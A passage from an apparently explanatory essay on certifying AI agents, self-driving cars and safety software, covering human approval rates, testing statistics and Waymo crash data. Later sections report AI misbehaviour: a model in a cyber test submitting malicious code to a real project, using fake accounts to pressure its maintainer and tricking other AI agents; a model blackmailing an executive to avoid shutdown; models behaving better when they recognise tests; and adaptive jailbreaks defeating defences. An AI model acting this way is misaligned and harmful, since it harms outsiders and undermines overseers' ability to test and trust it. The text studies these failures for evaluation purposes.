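People corrected many of the AI's errors on the bird photographs. On the hotel reviews, they overruled the AI when it was right more often than they corrected it when it was wrong, so c, the share of errors a human catches, was negative on net. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust the AI.

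AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so the human reviewer is now the weaker judge in more tasks. The reviewer can still be useful for safety, because the experiments mostly scored overall performance. A person who rejects ten harmless payments to stop a disastrous one would score badly by that measure while doing a good job.

People might also do better with more practice. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same studies and found that a typical participant did about 30 tasks in a single session, without learning which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave such feedback in any condition. When people got both feedback and the AI's explanations, the human and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone (g = 0.3, though the uncertainty interval includes zero).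 With explanations but no feedback, they did worse (g = −0.31). None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain this result.

### Approving what agents do

Programmers who use AI agents now approve a very large number of actions. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, found that new users had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, Blockchain News reported. Part of the rise may come from people adjusting the settings to suit preferences they already had, according to the study's text as reposted by The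 Greek Courier (2026).

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. This may be a sensible use of attention, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors they missed. On the hardest tasks, Claude stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. Those questions help only if the agent can tell when it's unsure, and several recent agents' confidence has been a poor predictor of their mistakes.

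Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users who still get permission prompts approve 97% of them. Most commands are harmless, so this rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. To test whether people would notice a harmful command, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what.

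The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some testers may have shown automation bias, which is undue trust in a machine's advice, while others may have been tired of clicking. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and missed 116. The testers had stopped only six of those 116, so adding a similar human reviewer for everything the check let through would have raised the total caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. That reviewer would have caught about 5% of the dangerous commands they saw, well below the testers' overall rate, because people tended to miss the same commands the software missed.

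Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and developers protecting their own work may read more carefully. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, since people may choose manual approval for their riskiest work.

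Reviewers of finished code also become more lenient over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects didn't rise, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

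Yu and colleagues think habit explains the rise in approvals better than justified trust does, mainly because the people who approved more also commented less. But a reviewer also has less to comment on when the code is good. The study didn't measure code quality, and the agents received updates during the period, so the reviewers may have been right to approve more.

### Where checking works

The same users who approve 97% of single commands reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before starting work. Some rejections will be matters of taste, but people are clearly reading the plans. Users see a plan once, in ordinary language, when they are already thinking about the task, and Claude doesn't start until they answer. A permission prompt may be the sixtieth that afternoon and may contain a line of code that takes a minute to understand.

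Checking also works better when people can undo the action. If an agent edits a shared document and the reviewer misses a mistake, somebody who notices it next week can restore the old version. Three people who each independently catch half of all errors will together catch 87.5% of them. A missile launch allows only one check, and a bank transfer to a fraudster may too.

Some work is much easier to check than to do. A clerk can check an invoice against a delivery note in seconds, even if she couldn't have negotiated the contract. But she has little chance of verifying an agent's forecast of next year's paper prices, so her approval of the forecast adds almost no protection against errors.

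A reviewer is also more useful if she forms her own opinion before seeing the machine's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 medical cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than doctors or AI alone, because doctors and AI made different kinds of errors. An approver who sees only the AI's answer and a button may make the same errors as the AI.

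### Approval steps in safety rules

A rule that counts human approval as a safeguard should specify what happens when the human does nothing. Without human action, Patriot in automatic mode fired and Uber's car kept going. If the system waits for an answer, an absent or distracted supervisor does less harm. But waiting doesn't protect against a supervisor who approves without reading, as most of Anthropic's testers seem to have done, and it isn't possible for a car approaching a pedestrian.

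Regulators should also be wary of companies that replace another safeguard with a human. Uber had technical reasons for disabling Volvo's automatic braking, but this left one person to do the job of two safety systems. An automated check can sometimes catch more than a person, and it doesn't get tired. But Anthropic's check missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and the company advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users are more likely to review those changes well if they haven't already had to review 50 trivial ones.

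The most useful rule would require companies to measure their reviewers' catch rate. A company could slip known errors into its reviewers' normal work, at their normal pace, and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 90 out of 100, their true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. The test takes little enough effort to repeat every few months, which is important because scrutiny may decline with experience. The rule could then base credit on the measured rate rather than on having an approval step.

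The planted errors have to include some that nobody has rehearsed. After 2003, the Army changed its training, and it now teaches Patriot crews to question the system's classifications. Yet Hawley reported in 2017 that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events did not go as expected.

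## How much testing certification would take

A company can use 100 planted errors to measure how often its reviewers miss errors, because they miss them fairly often. But a regulator certifying a car or an aircraft wants to rule out failures that should almost never happen. Most tests of a good system will find no failures, so the regulator has to know how low a failure rate such a result supports.

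### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails a share p of the time, and each trial is independent of the others. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run would take remarkable luck. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't reject satisfies

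(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. Since e⁻³ is almost exactly 0.05, np must be about 3:

95% upper limit on p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. The same formula gives very different amounts of testing for a car, an aircraft and an AI agent.

| System | Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|---|
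| Self-driving car | More than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | About 275 million miles |
| Flight-control software | More than one failure per billion hours | About 3 billion hours |
| AI agent | More than one failure per 1,000 tasks | About 3,000 tasks |

The car figures come from *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which uses a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers in the United States. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take about twelve and a half years to drive 275 million miles. If one person died during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Even then, the company would have shown only that its cars were no worse than human drivers. To measure the death rate to within 20%, it would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving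 alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before a company releases its cars.

Certifying aviation computers by testing is far less feasible. One computer would have to run for about 340,000 years without failing, and a thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 340 years.

A developer can easily run 3,000 tests on an agent, but even if the agent passes them all, its failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. If customers give the agent 10 million tasks a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero. To bring the upper limit down to ten failures a day, the developer would need to run 3 million tests without a failure.

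A developer can also exploit the 5% chance of passing by luck. If 20 versions of a system all have a failure rate exactly at the limit, on average one will pass. So a developer who keeps changing a system and retesting it until it passes has shown much less than one whose system passes at the first attempt, and a regulator should ask to see the failed tests too.

### Software that must almost never fail

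Engineers knew about this problem long before anyone wanted to certify a learned system. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing can't establish failure rates as low as one in 10 million to one in a billion for missions of one to ten hours. They also argued that two popular ways around the problem don't work.

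One approach was to extrapolate from past improvement. Software usually becomes more reliable as engineers find and fix its faults, and "reliability growth" models project this trend forward. But the most common faults tend to show up early, and each later one takes longer to find, so supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours with these models still takes an impractical amount of testing.

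The other approach was to have separate teams write the same program, so that one version could take over if another failed. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, a rate engineers could establish with only 300,000 hours of testing per version. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is ten times better than the aviation target. But if just one in 1,000 of each version's failures is shared, perhaps because both teams misread the same line of the specification, they will fail together once in 100 million hours, ten times worse than the target. Confirming by experiment that shared failures are rare enough would require running both versions for billions of hours. Supposedly separate checks can easily fail together, as they did when the Patriot crews all mistook the same jet for a missile.

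*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a rule of thumb. If a system has run for some time without failing, and assessors know nothing else about it, it has about a 50% chance of running for the same time again without failing. More generally, after t hours without failure, the chance of s more is t/(t + s). A system that has run for one year without failing therefore has about a 9% chance of running for another ten years without failing.

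*Design for Validation*, by Johnson and Butler, recounts that the British regulator certified the Airbus A320 but admitted that it could not fully verify the aircraft's software. IEC 61508, a later general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. Certifiers have had to rely heavily on other evidence, such as how engineers designed, wrote and checked the program.

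### Using what people already know

The rule of three leaves out what people knew about a system before the test. Bayesian methods combine that knowledge with the test results. Assessors start with a probability that the system is safe, called a prior, and adjust it after each trial.

Suppose a payment agent is either sound, and practically never fails, or flawed, and fails once in 1,000 tasks. Each test the agent passes multiplies the odds that it's flawed by 0.999. The number of passes needed for 95% confidence that it's sound depends heavily on how likely the assessors thought a flaw was before testing.

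| Confidence before testing | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | About 4,300 |
| 50% | About 2,900 |
| 80% | About 1,600 |
| 90% | About 750 |
| 95% | None |

Good earlier evidence can therefore save a lot of testing. Assessors who start at 90% confidence need about a quarter as many tests as those who start at 50%. But in the last row the assessors run no tests, so the certificate is only as reliable as whatever convinced them beforehand.

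Aviation is close to that last row. If engineers test flight software for 10,000 hours without a failure, they reduce the odds that it fails once in 100 million hours by only 0.01%, so they are almost exactly as confident as when they began. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that combining several kinds of evidence can support stronger claims than testing alone, but they didn't think it could support the most demanding ones.

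The prior has to rest on evidence other than the test. For hand-written software, assessors can read the code, examine the design and check how the same team's earlier products performed in similar jobs. They can read much less of a learned system. Its developer can offer simulations, tests of individual parts, and limits that keep the system out of difficult situations, but the most persuasive evidence is probably the record of earlier versions.

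Suppose 20 earlier versions all turned out to be safe. A standard formula adds one to the successes and two to the trials, which gives 21/22, or about a 95% chance that the next version will be safe too. But establishing that the first 20 were safe took a lot of use. The formula also assumes that the new version resembles the old ones, so a company that replaces a set of separate driving programs with a single end-to-end model can't rely on the old versions' record alone.

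A cautious assessor can limit herself to the one or two beliefs she can defend, then calculate with the worst prior that fits them. This saves her from having to invent detail, but it doesn't help if one of those beliefs is wrong.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

The robotaxi company Waymo now has the kind of record no developer can collect before release. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas.

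| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals here are based on the number of crashes and assume that the human benchmark is exact. The interval for serious injuries is wide because Waymo had only about three such crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

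Waymo builds the human benchmark from police crash reports and mileage data, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It counts every crash in which its car made contact while in traffic, whoever was at fault. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. It doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those rates are probably too low.

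Other features of the comparison favour Waymo. Its cars often travel empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. This can't explain the whole difference, because airbags also deploy in empty Waymos, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much as injuries. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day. According to Quartz (2026), analysts worry that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

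Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, reached a similar result by a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read descriptions of driverless-car crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, which is 0.32 times the human rate (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). The researchers still had to use Waymo's own mileage figures, because companies don't have to publish their mileage.

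Teoh and colleagues caution that a crash rate below the human average doesn't make a car "safe". British law's standard of a careful and competent driver would be harder to beat. Waymo also slightly overstated its new figures when it said in September that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. The 841 is its central estimate of injury crashes avoided, not a minimum, although one crash can injure several people.

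### Deaths

Waymo doesn't yet compare deaths separately because, it says, it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. It includes them in "serious injury or worse". The IIHS study found no fatal crashes, but human drivers in the same areas would average only about 1.1 in 50 million miles, and would have none over that distance about a third of the time.

Waymo's total is now very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. But their figure assumes that nobody dies, and it uses a national death rate that includes motorways and country roads. At the human rate in the IIHS study, a fleet would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. With so few, chance could account for a difference of two or three crashes.

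It's also hard to decide which deaths should count as failures. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The crash falls outside the dates and cities in Waymo's comparison, but a similar crash within them would count even if no driver could have avoided the man. Counting every crash prevents a company from excusing its own mistakes, but a death caused by somebody else's driving could then rule out the zero-failure calculation.

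### A new version starts from zero

Waymo's record shows that people can measure how well a learned system performs without being able to read its internal rules, as long as the failures are common enough to count. Regulators would get good evidence about minor crashes much sooner than about the worst ones, because rarer failures take more driving to measure. At the benchmark rates, a fleet needs about 0.8 million miles without an injury crash to show that it's no worse than human drivers on that measure. It needs about 14 million miles without a serious injury to show the same for serious injuries, and about 275 million without a death to show it for deaths.

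This evidence can support a decision to keep a fleet on the road or expand it, but not the original decision to allow the cars there, because the first passengers and pedestrians were exposed to the risk before anyone had the data. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies.

Waymo's record also covers more than one system. The company combines the miles from all its software releases because dividing them would leave too few for each. Its cars drove roughly 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June, or a little over half a million a day. If the whole fleet switched to a new release at that pace, Waymo would need nearly four weeks without a serious-injury crash to show, from that release's miles alone, that it was no worse than human drivers on that measure. Showing the same for deaths would take about 16 months without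 one, and Waymo would probably have replaced the release by then.

Waymo therefore relies on a separate process for new software. It tests each candidate against set criteria before release and uses a safety case to argue that the process is adequate. The crash record is a check on this process. If successive releases pass the tests and then have few crashes on the road, the tests probably measure something useful.

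A good average safety record doesn't rule out an occasional bad update. Suppose one update in 100 made serious crashes 100 times as frequent, and the rest changed nothing. The expected rate of serious crashes after the next update would be about twice the rate measured over a run of good ones. Waymo might detect the bad update within days, but only from crashes that had already hurt people.

Some faults don't show up clearly in crash totals. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A fleet can have a very low crash rate and still make the same dangerous mistake whenever it encounters a particular arrangement of cones. Fixing the mistake creates another version, which regulators then need a way to approve.

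### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three uses only whether each test passed. A test can provide more information if it also measures how close the system came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to predict failures that had not yet appeared in testing.

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and answer it once. The researchers call the chance that a particular query produces the unwanted output its "elicitation probability". They estimate it by running the query many times or from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. Two queries that both got a refusal may have very different chances of getting a dangerous answer next time.

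The method then applies extreme-value statistics, which hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of river levels. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Under fairly general conditions, the top scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. Extending the line gives a forecast for queries too rare to appear in the test.

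In a hypothetical example, the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-100 chance. The tenfold increase in queries halves the number of zeros in the odds, from four to two. If this pattern continues with each tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 queries would have a one-in-10 chance.

| Number of queries | Chance of a dangerous answer from the riskiest one | Source |
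|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 3 | Forecast |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably see no dangerous answers, even though the same model would probably give several in 100,000 queries.

To test this, the researchers took 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each one. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the riskiest among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000, that share rose to 86%. But the average error across all the settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

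The direction of the error also matters, because an underestimate may lead a developer to release a dangerous model. Jones and colleagues' method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, underestimated it 72% of the time.

Most of these tests measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little computation, but a real user could get the same information in many other wordings. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and looked for a key term that would make the instructions useful. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted when the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. Sampling answers comes closer to measuring what a developer needs to know, but it takes much more computation. An agent developer who wanted 100 runs of each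 of 3,000 tasks would have to pay for 300,000 runs.

The researchers also tested whether a developer's instructions, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant, would lead it to choose actions that gained power or avoided shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest chance of such a choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points where no instruction in the test had raised that chance above 50%. Developers most need forecasts in those cases, because ordinary testing would have found nothing wrong. The questions were multiple-choice, so the results may not show what a model would do when it had to act.

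The researchers checked forecasts for deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test. They expect the forecasts to hold at larger scales, but checking this against billions of real queries would be expensive. An agent that passes 3,000 tests and then handles 10 million tasks a day would exceed the checked range, about 3 million tasks, on its first day.

The forecasts also depend on the test queries coming from the same distribution as the real ones. The experiments guaranteed this because the researchers generated all the queries the same way and then split them into test and deployment sets. A developer can get closer to this by drawing tests from past customer requests, but customers find new uses, and attackers change their wording after a refusal. If real users start to send a kind of query the test lacked, the straight line won't reflect it.

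## Whether behaviour in tests carries over to use

A certificate based on tests assumes that use will resemble the test. The rule of three and the forecasts from near misses both depend on this assumption, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't make it true. A simple formula shows where it can break:

failure rate in use = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

Each w is the share of use that one kind of situation makes up, and each f is how often the system fails in that situation. Suppose an agent wrongly pays one in 1,000 ordinary invoices and one in five skilful forgeries. If one test invoice in 1,000 is a skilful forgery, the agent fails on about 0.12% of test invoices. If a gang later forges one in 20 of the invoices the agent receives, just as skilfully, the failure rate rises to about 1.1%, although the agent has not changed.

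The failure rates themselves can also differ between tests and use if a system behaves differently when it recognises a test. The formula gives only an average, which can hide cases where all the copies fail together.

### New conditions

A chatbot works under different conditions when it advises patients than when it is tested. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues measured the difference. When they gave GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ full descriptions of ten medical scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases.

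The researchers then asked 1,298 people in Britain to work through the same scenarios as if they were the patient. Those who used a model named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group without the models. They often left out symptoms, and they didn't always pick the right suggestion when the model offered it. Newer models may ask better questions, but nobody could have predicted the second figure from the first. Mexico raised a similar concern in the UN weapons talks when it asked for tests that reproduce real combat.

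### Opponents who adapt

An attacker will study a system's test results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences meant to stop people from tricking language models into breaking their rules. Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks got through, but they had usually tested against a fixed list of attacks written before the defence existed.

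Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences, keeping whatever came closest to working and changing the rest. For most of the defences, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded.

An opponent chooses the weights (w) in the formula, so the average failure rate means little. A certifier needs to know the highest failure rate (f) that anyone can find, and how much time and money finding it takes. A developer's report that a paid team needed 200 hours to break a system is more useful than a 99% pass rate on a public list of tests.

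### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a failure of this kind while testing Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to invited organisations. In a standard security exercise, the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had switched off the usual cyber safeguards and deliberately left the model connected to the internet.

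AISI had also misconfigured the task, so it had no apparent solution, according to Cyber Daily. The testers hadn't told the model not to deceive outsiders, because they thought its training made the instruction unnecessary.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise, created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

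Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated "personas", so an obvious explanation is that it mistakenly believed they weren't real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI by replaying the scenario (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its full record with a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 steps, with a simulator supplying the responses, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

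Once it was given about four extra facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even 16 extra facts did not change its attack rate, and it continued the attack in every run.

An explicit ban reduced attacks much more. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. Developers would normally put such a ban in their instructions rather than in a summary, and it might work better there.

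### Stated judgement and action

Anyone who relied on Mythos 5's answers to questions about right and wrong would have predicted few attacks. This is a problem for certification, because questions are the quickest kind of safety test to run. A tester can ask a model thousands of them in an afternoon, while one realistic long task can take hours.

Mythos 5 wasn't the only model with this gap. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in circumstances where they would say, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

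The models' written reasoning partly explains this. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 also gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers keep such a file.

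Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect it comes from training that rewards finishing the task. Their evidence for that cause is indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

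Asking a model about its conduct afterwards is also unreliable. The Decoder reports that in an earlier AISI study of cheating in security tests, models described their own conduct as wrong in fewer than half of cases.

### Newer models and recognised tests

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges to find out how common such attacks are. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and when a model didn't try, they looked at why.

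| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
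| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros in the table shouldn't count equally. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so it might attack more often if the attack were easier. A certifier who saw only the scores would judge GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 equally safe.

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did much better, but were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from recognising the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

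The difference could be very large in use. An imaginary model might attack 60% of the time when it believes the situation is real, and never when it believes it is being tested. If it recognised 99.5% of tests, it would score 0.3%, the same as Mythos 5.1. This is an extreme case, and nothing in the study shows that Mythos 5.1 is like this, but the score alone can't rule it out.

Suspicion that a test isn't real can also raise a model's attack rate. In its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs. A model that thinks nothing is real may attack more freely than it would in real use, so Astra's 32% attack rate could be too high, though it was still breaking the limits of its task.

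A model can also recognise things that its reasoning doesn't mention. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 suggested without being asked that the exercise was a test of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). When the researchers asked it what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified a test of alignment, though some of those may be guesses that the question prompted.

To recognise tests reliably, a model must also avoid mistaking real use for a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) had models judge 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen example of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.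 Models have improved a lot since then, so people may no longer be better at this.

Some direct evidence indicates that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Lynch, Wright and colleagues put models in charge of a fictional company's email, where they could blackmail an executive who planned to shut them down. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so something else about the runs may account for part of this very large gap.

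### Copies that fail together

A company that deploys a model may run thousands of copies with the same weights. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of several models. Ten of those runs included a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. A company that used only Mythos 5 would have had the problem throughout its business.

Copies of a model are also poor checks on each other because they share weaknesses, as separately written versions of flight software do. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about 21% of its runs. If two copies failed independently, both would do so in about 4% of runs, but if they always failed in the same situations, both would do so in about 21%.

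AISI's replays look more like the second case, since every copy that started from the same edited summary went on to attack. But they all started with notes from a run that was already planning the attack, which made them more likely to behave the same way. Copies can also influence each other directly. iTnews reports that one Mythos 5 run left an account and instructions for other agents taking the same test.

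A copy of Mythos 5 that only reviews an action might do better than one trying to finish the task, because the model often gave the right answer when the researchers asked it separately. But a reviewer that reads the first copy's excuses may accept them. After a similar incident in its own testing, Anthropic concluded that its monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's bad reasoning made its actions look justified.

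### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Good test results are hard to interpret, and this affects claims about whole families of models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July, partly because severe, hidden misalignment across many situations was "very unlikely". Anthropic based this judgement on four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It judged such misalignment "unlikely" based on two of these and only "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two.

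Four moderate pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion if each would be wrong for a different reason. But a model that recognises tests could undermine at least two of the four, because Anthropic also judged its earlier models partly by testing them. The company lists among the report's limitations that a model might recognise tests without this being detected.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

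That last doubt matters a lot for certification. Suppose, as an invented example, that a method gives a "low risk" result 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. A "low risk" result then multiplies the odds that the risk is low by only 1.5, so someone who started at even odds would end up with a 60% chance that the risk is low.

A conclusion that rests on limited capabilities also goes out of date quickly. METR's time horizons are doubling every few months, so evaluators have to repeat the assessment often, and at some point capabilities will no longer be limited enough to support the conclusion.

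Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### More realistic tests

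Testers can make a test harder to recognise by building it from records of real work, as AISI did in its replays. The researchers still left GPT-6 Astra out of that part of the study because it too often identified the test as a possible simulation.

The most realistic tests use real websites and real people, but the July incident shows the risks of doing so. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default. This is clearly the right decision, but it may make the tests easier for a model to recognise, since a simulator has to generate every page and reply.

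Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning describes the target as simulated. Models can wrongly believe that a real target is simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. The models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

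### Monitoring after release

A developer can also watch what a model does in use, where the conditions are the real ones. Some failures there are easy to notice. Anthropic (2026) describes an AI agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts, after he rejected code the agent had submitted.

Less noticeable failures take a lot of searching to find. Anthropic first looked through about 141,000 test transcripts and found three of its four incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and in August it found the fourth incident, from January, among them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from training and testing, not customers' use. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others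 as serious.

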